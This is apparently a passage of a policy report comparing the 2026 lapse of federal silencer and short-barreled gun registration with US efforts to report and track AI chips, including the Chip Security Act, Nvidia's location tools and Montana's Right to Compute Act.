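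Hendrix's order protected only the plaintiffs and, in some cases, their members and customers. OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) called the result a "confusing patchwork". Whether a buyer had to register a silencer could depend on which shop they bought it from or which gun group they belonged to.

The government had a week to ask for a delay. On 11 August, 47 members of Congress urged the Justice Department not to appeal and to apply the ruling to everyone. They wrote that the registration rules had "rested only on the taxing power" (Office of Senator Daines, 2026). The department did not ask for a delay, and the order took effect on 13 August. On 24 September the department told Congress that it would not appeal, and on 9 October ATF announced that it would stop enforcing the rules nationwide. ATF describes this as applying the ruling to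 all Americans "through enforcement discretion", meaning that the administration chose to do so without a court order requiring it.

### What the Justice Department still enforces

ATF's announcement, reprinted in WBIW's *ATF issues guidance on National Firearms Act transfers* (2026), leaves the 1934 Act fully in force for machine guns and destructive devices, including the $200 tax. The 1986 freeze on machine guns also remains. The announcement is therefore narrower than some celebrations suggested, including an earlier article about the August ruling in the NRA's magazine American Rifleman, headed *A Victory That Ends A Gun Registry*.

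For the other categories, ATF will not enforce the requirements to apply for approval, register, or obtain a tax stamp, but it will keep running the system on a "voluntary basis". Some owners will still need it because about 15 states require people to go through the federal process, according to Richer's (2026) Associated Press report, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*.

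The ordinary gun laws also still apply. Silencers and short-barreled guns count as firearms under the Gun Control Act, so licensed dealers must run background checks and keep a record of each sale. But private sellers can now transfer these items without a check in states that do not require one for private sales, as Lickenbrock (2026) points out in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA “Liberty and Justice For All”*. The officials' claim, reported by Richer, that buyers will face a check "in all cases" therefore seems too broad. ATF has also stopped enforcing the 1934 Act's marking rules for these items, so a homemade silencer may have no serial number to trace.

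A separate criminal law bars dealers from selling short-barreled rifles and shotguns without specific authorisation from the Attorney General. The Texas ruling did not affect this law, according to *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (Lickenbrock, 2026). Since the Attorney General also announced the new policy, dealers probably face little risk under this law for now.

The government has in effect replaced a central registry of new silencers and short-barreled guns with sellers' records. If police recover one that came from a shop, ATF may still be able to trace it to the first buyer, but the agency can no longer count on a list of current owners.

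### Why the register lasted, and why most categories fell away

The 1934 Act's narrow scope kept most gun owners out of the argument but did not win over the organisations that represent them. NRA-ILA says it will "fiercely oppose the registration of any firearms" and wants to dismantle the Act entirely. For most of the register's history, though, the NRA gave priority to other disputes.

The number of owners seems to have mattered a good deal. During the 2025 government shutdown, the gun industry's trade association said that silencers were legal in 42 states and that more than 3 million gun owners used them, according to Thinking Afield's *NSSF Urges Justice Department to Resume NFA and Import Processing*. Those owners had an interest in easier rules, and manufacturers and shops wanted to sell them more silencers. On the day of ATF's announcement, one large retailer said it would soon ship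 silencers to 30,000 dealers.

Few people have a similar interest in loosening the rules on machine guns. The freeze has kept the number in private hands small, and current owners' guns would lose value if new ones came onto the market.

People also came to see silencers as less dangerous. In 1934 silencers, like machine guns, were seen as gangsters' equipment. Kobach and the industry now describe them as hearing protection, although Everytown points to their use in recent killings. The image of machine guns has not improved in the same way, which probably helps explain why Congress kept the tax on them. The effect of image is hard to separate from the effect of the number of owners, since people are less likely to fear something their neighbours use at the shooting range.

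The tax gave the register a sound legal basis for decades, but it also allowed Congress to undermine the register without voting to repeal it. Even then, enforcement did not have to end, because the ruling came from a single district judge and the government could have appealed. A chip registry could rest on Congress's power over interstate commerce, a more natural basis for tracking expensive goods that companies ship around the country. It would then be less exposed to this legal attack, but a president who disliked it could still decline to enforce it.

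There is little sign that registration became unworkable. ATF said it had processed more of these forms in 2026 than in all of 2025, and faster than before. The zero tax made registering cheaper but also weakened the legal case for requiring registration.

A future administration could resume enforcement, but it could not easily restore the register. ATF warns that the 1934 Act still treats unregistered weapons as contraband, and that federal law generally does not let people register them later. This is partly because the 1968 amendments moved registration to when someone makes or transfers a weapon. If the policy changed, a person who openly bought a silencer from a shop in November 2026 could face felony penalties and would have no ordinary way to comply.

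The government could solve this with another amnesty, which the 1968 law allows for up to 90 days. But it would again depend on owners coming forward, including people who don't appear in any dealer's records because they made their weapons or bought them privately. A chip registry that lapsed for a few years would have a similar gap, because officials would have to find out who had bought chips in the meantime and where those chips had gone.

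## Federal attempts to make companies report or track AI chips, 2023 to 2026

The US government has tried twice to find out who holds AI chips and where. The first attempt, in 2023, required owners of very large computing clusters in the United States to report them. That requirement ended in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule. The second is the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025 that would track chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Chip companies have resisted the bill, mostly because of its effects on sales and product design. There is little sign of the public anger that met ATF's 1978 plan for quarterly gun reports.

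### Reporting large clusters, 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing the most powerful models had to describe their training runs, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence.

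Under the order's temporary thresholds, a company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data came mainly from biological sequences. It also had to report any cluster whose machines sat in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, so the cluster threshold was about 100,000 H100s, or about $3 billion worth of chips.

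The two main thresholds were fairly consistent with each other. A cluster that just met the second, running at 40 percent of its top speed, would reach the first, 10^26 operations, in about 29 days. But both thresholds would have been far too high to enforce the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about a month, and its owner would not have had to report anything to Commerce.

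In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to notify it each quarter if they had trained a model above the 10^26 threshold or acquired a cluster above the 10^20 threshold, or planned to do either within six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds.

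This would have been the closest thing to a federal list of domestic AI computing, but not a chip registry. Companies would have reported clusters rather than individual chips, without serial numbers or a record of each resale. A company could also have kept 90,000 H100s at each of several sites without reporting them, as long as it did not train a model above the limit.

Like ATF's 1978 plan, the proposal called for quarterly reports, but ATF's plan would have covered every licensed gun dealer in the country. Opposition to the AI order was also more partisan than opposition to ATF's plan. Republican critics argued that the Defense Production Act was meant for emergencies and military supply, and did not give the president general power to supervise AI companies. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation.

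President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never issued the final rule. Congress did not need to pass a rider, as it had in 1978, because the rule rested on an order that the next president could revoke. The reporting duty ended with the rest of the order, including parts about discrimination and federal hiring, so its end is weak evidence of how strongly anyone objected to reporting clusters in particular.

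The new administration was open to tracking chips abroad. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification, which confirms that a chip is where its owner says it is, to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Congress already had a bill on location verification by then.

### Which chips the Chip Security Act covers

Representatives Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan) and Bill Foster (D-Illinois) lead the Chip Security Act in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) leads it in the Senate. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a version of the act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) covers advanced chips that already fall under certain export controls, and computers containing them. It excludes products that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, ordinary central processors, and chips that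 mainly route network traffic. A gaming PC would therefore be outside the law, even if its owner took it abroad.

The bill applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The June amendment also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the rules to chips in the United States. An American company could buy 100,000 chips for a data center in Texas without reporting anything under the bill.

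For exported chips, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has illegally diverted the product to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country Commerce names. Despite the name, this need not be a device in the chip. Huizenga lists several options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the data center where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-based company, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
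- signals between the chip and a trusted "landmark" server;
- any other method that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The second option would suit a large American cloud company with data centers overseas. The company would have to show that it continuously controls the chips, including their repair and disposal, but would not have to install a tracking system.

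The signalling option measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location. The server sends a message that only that chip can answer. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without stealing the secret key that identifies it. If somebody unplugs the chip or takes it offline, the server can detect only that it has stopped replying.

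Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not to identify which building an inspector should visit.

None of these methods would show how a chip is being used. A Chinese company could rent chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet, and every chip would pass its location check. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), Commerce addressed this separately in a rule announced on 16 November 2026. Overseas data centers now need a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance (a measure used in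 export law), equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

### A possible registry of exported chips

Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce "may" keep a record of the chips the law covers, including each chip's location and current end-user. This enforcement power is more relevant to a chip registry than the mechanisms are. Commerce could also verify ownership and location in whatever way it considered appropriate. If it used these powers fully and kept the record up to date, it would have a registry of American AI chips abroad.

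The Chip Security Act would let Commerce set up a registration system for exported chips without new legislation, which is almost the reverse of section 926(a).

The record would be optional, and a future Commerce Secretary might choose not to keep it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) argues that it should be mandatory, partly because it "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". Rehman supports a treaty to pause AI development and disclaims legal expertise. The bill's sponsors present the record as a way to catch smugglers, but at least one supporter already has a second use in mind, so opponents might not believe that its purpose will stay the same.

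### What changed between May 2025 and June 2026

As the bill moved through Congress, its timetable became slower and its requirements less demanding. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), shows much of the original wording alongside proposed changes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026 and passed a revised version, which Rehman compares with the original. Huizenga's amendment followed in June.

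| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year, after a study due at 210 days |
| How far the duty goes | Location verification for every covered export | Verification of diversion, as far as practicable | Verification of diversion, as far as Commerce's own study recommends |
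| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required by a rule due within one year | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| If the study finds suitable ones | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The last two changes could cause the longest delays. Commerce would have up to two years to finish the study and up to two more to act on it, so better mechanisms might arrive four years after the law passed, as Rehman points out. These are deadlines, so Commerce could move faster. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry led to the delays, which is plausible but hard to confirm from the texts.

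The June amendment added the initial study. Commerce would assess possible mechanisms, their costs and their feasibility, consulting chip companies and outside experts, and would then require only what matched its own recommendations. If Commerce concluded that frequent company statements were enough, it might never require a chip to respond to a signal.

The scope of the longer-term study also narrowed. The 2025 wording included "workload verification methods", which check what kind of computation a chip is running, and methods to change how illegally acquired chips work. The June amendment omits both but keeps a general clause about other methods of preventing unauthorised use. Workload verification was probably the most valuable item on the list for detecting prohibited training.

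Both versions also let Commerce waive the law's requirements, in response to the worry that customers will buy untracked foreign chips instead. Under the July 2025 draft, Commerce could do so with seven days' notice to Congress if it had first extended export controls to competing foreign-made chips and found that this had not solved the problem. The waiver in the later June version looks harder to use casually. It sets three conditions, including an "undue burden" on American competitiveness, and requires 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis.

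Between the July 2025 draft and the June amendment, Congress relaxed the deadlines but made the possible registry more complete. Under the draft, Commerce could demand information for its record only from companies with an export licence or similar authorisation. The amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip, which would include the resellers and server builders through whom smugglers have obtained chips.

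### Objections from the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. The association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had taken a different position in private, telling him that chip tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of the magazine's report, Foster had worked through the technical questions with Nvidia representatives and described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

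Foster helps lead the bill, so he had an interest in making the industry's objection look insincere. But his account is believable, because in December 2025 Nvidia had announced its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and can indicate which country they are in. The two statements also conflict less than the headlines suggest, since the trade association represents many companies besides Nvidia and claimed only that the mandates might be infeasible. A company may also oppose a legal requirement to build something it already knows how to build.

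One objection to requiring location mechanisms is their cost. Congress accepted that the costs were uncertain, since the June amendment orders Commerce to estimate them and to examine whether each method would slow the chips down. Supporters can reply that the bill lets companies choose cheap methods. The bill also rules out any location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, so Nvidia would not have to redesign a chip. This makes the mechanisms cheaper and lets them cover existing chips, but software is generally easier to tamper with than hardware.

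Nvidia's public objections in 2025 were about security. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that August that building kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely) and backdoors (hidden means of access) into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. Congress largely accepted this point. The July 2025 draft already stated that the law did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area), or anything else that would undermine the product's cybersecurity. The June version changed "undermine" to "meaningfully undermine", which seems to allow a small added risk.

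Ruling out remote kill switches answers only part of the objection, because software that reports a chip's location also gives attackers something to exploit. But that risk is much smaller than the risk from a kill switch, and some people have publicly argued as if the two were the same.

Foreign customers may also distrust a chip that reports to a server trusted by the US government. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that some customers or countries might not accept the company's location tool (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad, and the June amendment directs Commerce to be flexible where local law requires it.

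Supporters answer that tracking could lead to more exports. Under the bill, Commerce would recommend whether to loosen export controls for countries that receive chips with security mechanisms. The July 2025 draft also raised the possibility of faster licensing for products with better security mechanisms. A government confident it can detect diversion has less reason to refuse a sale to, say, Malaysia. In 1978, by contrast, ATF offered gun dealers nothing in return for their quarterly reports.

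The threat of losing customers may also be weaker than it sounds. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, a lobbying group that favours a hard line on China, quotes a former US official who said the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. Buyers would have to give up a lot of computing power to avoid tracking, at least while that gap lasts.

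According to the same alert, supporters back the bill mainly because they believe the present system is failing. The alert cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion in controlled Nvidia chips was smuggled into China in three months, and a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time. FDD Action argues that Commerce's export-control staff cannot keep up with smuggling on this scale unless companies are able and required to report it.

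### Nvidia's change of course

Nvidia spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to weaken chip legislation. In 2025, with White House support, it successfully lobbied to remove a related measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the China chip provisions in the next defence bill.

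By the end of November, Nvidia was adopting some of the measures itself, including the requirement that foreign GPU-rental companies, known as neoclouds, use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia was also creating a team for national security and global intelligence. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software estimates location from data about the servers and from communication delays, and that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If the number is close to 100,000, it is less than a quarter of the chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 and 2025, by the estimate Tavenner cites. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

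Nvidia has also begun asking neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips to them, according to a report in The Information that Faisal summarises. It can take chips back if a data center runs late. Nvidia has not published these terms and declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia can enforce its demands by refusing to sell. Neoclouds may resent this, but they have few other suppliers while chips are scarce.

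In his written testimony to senators, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and offered to share information and work with the government. At the hearing, he said he believed that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. He called knowing the end users "a real problem", since they are not Nvidia's customers. This is close to the argument for a registry that tracks chips through each resale, although Huang did not propose one.

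Nvidia had strong reasons to sound cooperative. Senators were questioning Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspected of diverting chips to China, and about his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Even so, it was much harder for Nvidia to oppose a smuggling bill than it had been a year earlier.

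### Into the defence bill

The Chip Security Act's supporters attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so it is a good way to advance a measure that might not get its own vote. Opponents of the 1978 gun rule used a spending bill for much the same reason.

In July 2026, a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill was due to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item reprinted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment. *Tech* reported significant opposition to all three in the tech industry, and the administration had not taken a public position.

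Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, first endorsed the three chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

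The Chip Security Act was therefore very likely to be in the final defence bill, but the negotiators had not released its text by 4 December. It is unclear whether they kept the June wording, including the optional record and the exemption for chips in the United States. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

### Who resisted, and what they were defending

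Four Republicans and four Democrats, including Huizenga and Foster, introduced the bill in the House. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backs all three measures and wants "any chip that leaves the United States" to carry a tag showing which country it goes to. Scott told the December hearing that senators were "of one mind" on national security. He asked whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators debating the gun bill in 1985 were much more worried about too much oversight.

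Scandals helped opposite sides in the two debates. Stories of a regulator mistreating gun collectors and small dealers moved Congress in the early 1980s. In 2026, the stories were about Nvidia, a very rich company whose chips kept turning up in China. Nvidia's troubles probably helped persuade Scott and the last doubters, but they do not explain the bill's earlier progress. The House committee had passed it in March, and by July Senate negotiators had agreed to include it.

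The resistance came mainly from companies and their trade association, which raised the usual business objections, such as cost, product security and lost sales. They won several concessions, including longer deadlines, a ban on required hardware changes and a waiver. Lobbying of this kind tends to weaken a law rather than stop it. It also differs from the NRA's campaign because the chip companies could settle with Congress on technical terms, while a gun owner who believes that any list will lead to confiscation cannot accept a slower or cheaper one.

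That may be partly because the bill places no requirements on Americans who use chips in the United States. Most of the burden falls on foreign data centers, whose operators can't vote in American elections. If Congress had tried to record the location and owner of every AI chip in the country, it would have affected American cloud companies, universities and start-ups, and critics could have raised constitutional and privacy objections that hardly arise for exports. The 2023 reporting duty applied domestically, but only to a handful of giant companies and for too short a time to show how a wider group would react.

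Foster's next bill could be a better test. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill requiring a licence to operate advanced GPUs, which would be checked before a chip could connect. If the bill covered chips inside the United States, it would place a stricter requirement on chip owners than Congress has ever placed on most rifle owners, since federal law does not require ordinary gun owners to have a licence.

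## State right-to-compute laws

In April 2025, when no American government had set up a registry of AI chips, Montana passed the Right to Compute Act, which limits how far government may restrict the ownership and use of computers. The act is the closest AI equivalent of the gun-registry ban, but it is a much weaker obstacle to a registry. It probably allows a simple duty to report chips, and it does not bind the federal government. Several other states have considered similar laws, but by late 2026 only Montana appeared to have enacted one.

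### What Montana's law requires

In the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature found that the state constitution's rights to acquire, possess and protect property and to free expression imply a basic right to own and use technology, including computers. The Act protects "computational resources", which it defines as almost anything that processes, stores or sends data, so the Act covers a building full of AI chips.

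If the government restricts people's ability to own or use these things for lawful purposes, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights. A compelling interest must be "of the highest order", and the government must be unable to achieve it by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

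- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially children, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centers, such as excessive noise.

Other interests can qualify too. Even for these four, the government would still have to show that its particular measure was necessary and narrow.

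The Act also places one duty on AI users. Anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, such as part of the power grid, must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised national or international framework. A plan written to satisfy federal rules is enough. Lawmakers removed the original bill's requirement for a way to shut the system down. The duty applies only where the AI makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define, and there is no penalty for failing to comply.

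Montana's Senate passed the bill 50 to 0. The House passed it 61 to 38, with all voting Republicans in favour and all but three Democrats against, according to *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich 2025). Supporters have since called the law broadly bipartisan, which fits the Senate vote much better than the House vote.

### From crypto mining to a model bill

The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had already led the effort for a 2023 law to protect cryptocurrency miners, who earn digital coins by running large numbers of computers. The Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* bars cities and counties from imposing requirements on mining businesses that they do not also impose on data centers. They also may not keep these businesses out of industrial zones, or stop people from mining at home except through existing noise rules.

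The 2025 bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana. Tanner Avery, who directs its technology work, told Pluribus News in *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* that the bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills introduced in the states the year before. Keith Ammon, a New Hampshire representative, was proposing a constitutional amendment on the same subject, and said he had drafted it largely because of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order, which included the duty to report large computing clusters, therefore provoked some organised opposition outside the chip industry, but Ammon objected to the order as a whole because he thought it would favour big companies over start-ups.

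The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state lawmakers, adopted its own version, the *Right to Compute Act*, on 11 August 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). Montana's law was then four months old, so ALEC seems to have copied it. ALEC's act has the same test and four examples of compelling interests as Montana's law, but leaves out the duty to write a risk management policy. ALEC advises states to place the law alongside their rules on regulatory takings, which deal with regulations that reduce the value of private property.

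### What happened in other states

New Hampshire rejected the idea twice in 2026. Ammon's amendment would have provided that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed", the same words that end the Second Amendment. A House committee voted 17 to 0 against it, and the full House rejected it on 7 January, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6* (2025).

Ammon's second attempt was an ordinary bill, HB 1124, which closely followed the ALEC model. The House passed it by voice vote in March, the same week representatives rejected a one-year moratorium on new data centers, as Business NH Magazine reported in *‘Right to Compute’ Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop*. The Senate voted on it in May, but the bill ended up in "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

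An Ohio House committee approved an amended version of the state's bill on 10 June 2026, but the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page showed no vote by the full House as of August. The bill will lapse if neither chamber acts before the two-year session ends this month.

Witnesses supporting the Ohio bill included the state chamber of commerce, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and several free-market think tanks. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) lists only one opponent, the environmental group Alliance for the Great Lakes.

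A similar measure in Idaho never got out of committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Gizmodo also named South Dakota as a state considering a right to compute, but in March 2026 South Dakota enacted something close to the opposite. The South Dakota Legislature's *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens* (2026) is meant to protect residents from higher utility costs and to "clarify authority to regulate data centers". South Carolina lawmakers have also introduced a bill similar to Montana's.

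The headline about these laws "spreading" was premature. State politics was moving against data centers by then. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted 47 data-center measures enacted by the end of July, of which 16 imposed new regulations and two increased incentives.

### Could Montana register AI chips?

Suppose Montana's commerce department issued a rule requiring anyone with more than 1,000 AI chips in the state to register each chip's serial number, owner and location. A thousand H100s cost roughly $30 million, so the rule would apply to companies and perhaps a few universities. No court appears to have interpreted the Act yet, so the analysis below is based on its text.

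The Act applies only if the rule restricts owning or using the chips, and a simple filing duty arguably does neither, because the owner would send in a list and go on running every chip as before. The Act's definition of "government actions" also favours the department. It covers only measures that restrict the "common or intended use" of the equipment, and keeping a serial number private is not a common or intended use of a chip.

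The owner could reply that the same definition lists a "condition" and a "permit" among possible restrictions on use. If the department could order a company to switch off unregistered chips, registration would be a condition of using them. A rule requiring approval before chips move, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would also be a condition of use. A court would probably accept a plain reporting duty backed by modest fines but treat a ban on running unregistered chips as a restriction.

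The Montana Legislature's *Gun Owners Access to Justice Act* (2023), a bill that passed both chambers, used broader wording than the state's Right to Compute Act. It defined a "burden" to include anything that would "directly or indirectly constrain". Under that definition, a chip owner could much more easily argue that a registry is a burden. The gun bill also provided for court proceedings and attorney fees, while the Right to Compute Act does not say who can sue or what they can win.

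The New Hampshire bill would have been a bigger obstacle to a registry than Montana's law. The bill's text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026) would have protected privacy as well as property and expression, so an owner could have objected to the registry itself without arguing that it interfered with anyone's computing.

If a Montana court did find a restriction, the department would have to name a compelling interest, and none of the four listed examples fits. The obvious candidate is preventing dangerous training runs. This has some support in the Act's preamble, which cites industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computers "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". But if no law prohibited any kind of training, the department would struggle to explain what violations its registry was meant to detect.

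Even with such a prohibition, it would be hard to prove that the registry was necessary, because a company could avoid it by putting its chips in Wyoming. A chip owner could also propose a less restrictive method, such as letting companies keep their own inventories and show them to an inspector on request.

The 1,000-chip threshold would help the state's case somewhat. That many H100s could reach the draft treaty's ceiling on training in about a month, so the rule would cover only owners who could plausibly break such a limit. The line is still arbitrary, because a company with 999 chips would not have to register and could reach the ceiling only about 40 minutes later. The rule would also cover film studios and medical researchers who own many chips but never train a large model. A registry that restricted use would probably fail the test if Montana acted alone.

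The legislature would be in a stronger position than the department. The Act's text binds every branch of state government, but it is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can override it with another. Lawmakers could write into a chip registry law that it applies despite the Right to Compute Act. An owner would then have to persuade a court that the registry violated the state constitution. The court might give some weight to lawmakers' finding that the constitution protects computing, but it would decide for itself what the constitution means.

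In practice, Montana's Act mostly restrains agencies, cities and counties. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) section appears in a chapter of the code headed "State agency actions affecting private property". The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments, and its definition of a state agency expressly excludes the legislature. Of these measures, only New Hampshire's failed amendment would have bound the legislature itself.

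### Why a state law would not stop a federal registry

Montana's Act defines a government entity as a unit of state or local government, and under a separate clause nothing in the Act is to be read as overriding federal law. The Act could not override it anyway, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Montana tried to limit federal power over guns in 2009, when it passed a law declaring that guns made and kept in the state were beyond Congress's power to regulate. A federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2013. If Congress created a national chip registry, a company in Montana would have to register like any other.

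Congress could not order Montana officials to run a chip registry. The Supreme Court established this limit in Printz v. United States (1997), after a Montana sheriff objected to carrying out background checks on gun buyers under the Brady Act. The limit would hinder a chip registry only slightly, since the Commerce Department could collect reports directly from manufacturers and owners.

Section 926(a), the 1986 ban on a federal gun registry, is narrower than Montana's Act but much harder for officials to get around. It expressly bars the federal agency that would otherwise register guns from doing so, so there is no need to argue over whether a list restricts the use of a gun. Montana's Act sets a general standard that could apply to many different rules, and whether it blocks a registry depends on how a judge reads the word "restrict". The equivalent for chips would be a federal law forbidding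 the Commerce Department to list chips inside the United States. The Chip Security Act's exemption for domestic chips does not forbid such a list.

### The arguments for and against a right to compute

Supporters of right-to-compute laws want the government to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict the tools people use. Fraud and harassment would remain illegal whether or not somebody used a computer, but the government would have to justify restrictions on computing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Pluribus News that innovators would be "innocent until proven guilty".

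Supporters of these laws worry most that people will need government permission to use powerful computers. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They concede that California's SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill with requirements based on computing power, was meant to cover only the largest developers. But they argue that once a government regulates computing above one threshold, it will find it easier to lower that threshold.

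This is the gun owners' argument about registration, applied to computing power, and some of the chip proposals give it some basis, although they come from researchers and are not bills. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, for example, would have to keep falling if training methods kept improving. Barkley and Chinault also fear rules that would force people to rent computing power from large cloud companies, and *The Closing Window* proposes limits on direct sales that would force small buyers to do so.

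Supporters also expect economic benefits. The James Madison Institute article argues that states offering a clear presumption in favour of computing will attract more data centers, bringing jobs and power-grid upgrades.

Critics say right-to-compute laws could mainly benefit large corporations by making it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects, Gizmodo reports. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, called the idea "deeply out of touch" because polls show strong public support for AI rules.

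The critics are mostly right about who would benefit, at least in the short term. States have shown little interest in restricting laptops or home servers, while many local governments want to restrict data centers. Montana's definition of computational resources includes "infrastructure", so a county that wanted to cap the size of a data center might have to meet the Act's test. The nuisance exception would help a county limit noise, but perhaps not address complaints about electricity prices. In the registry example, every holder of more than 1,000 chips would be a large organisation.

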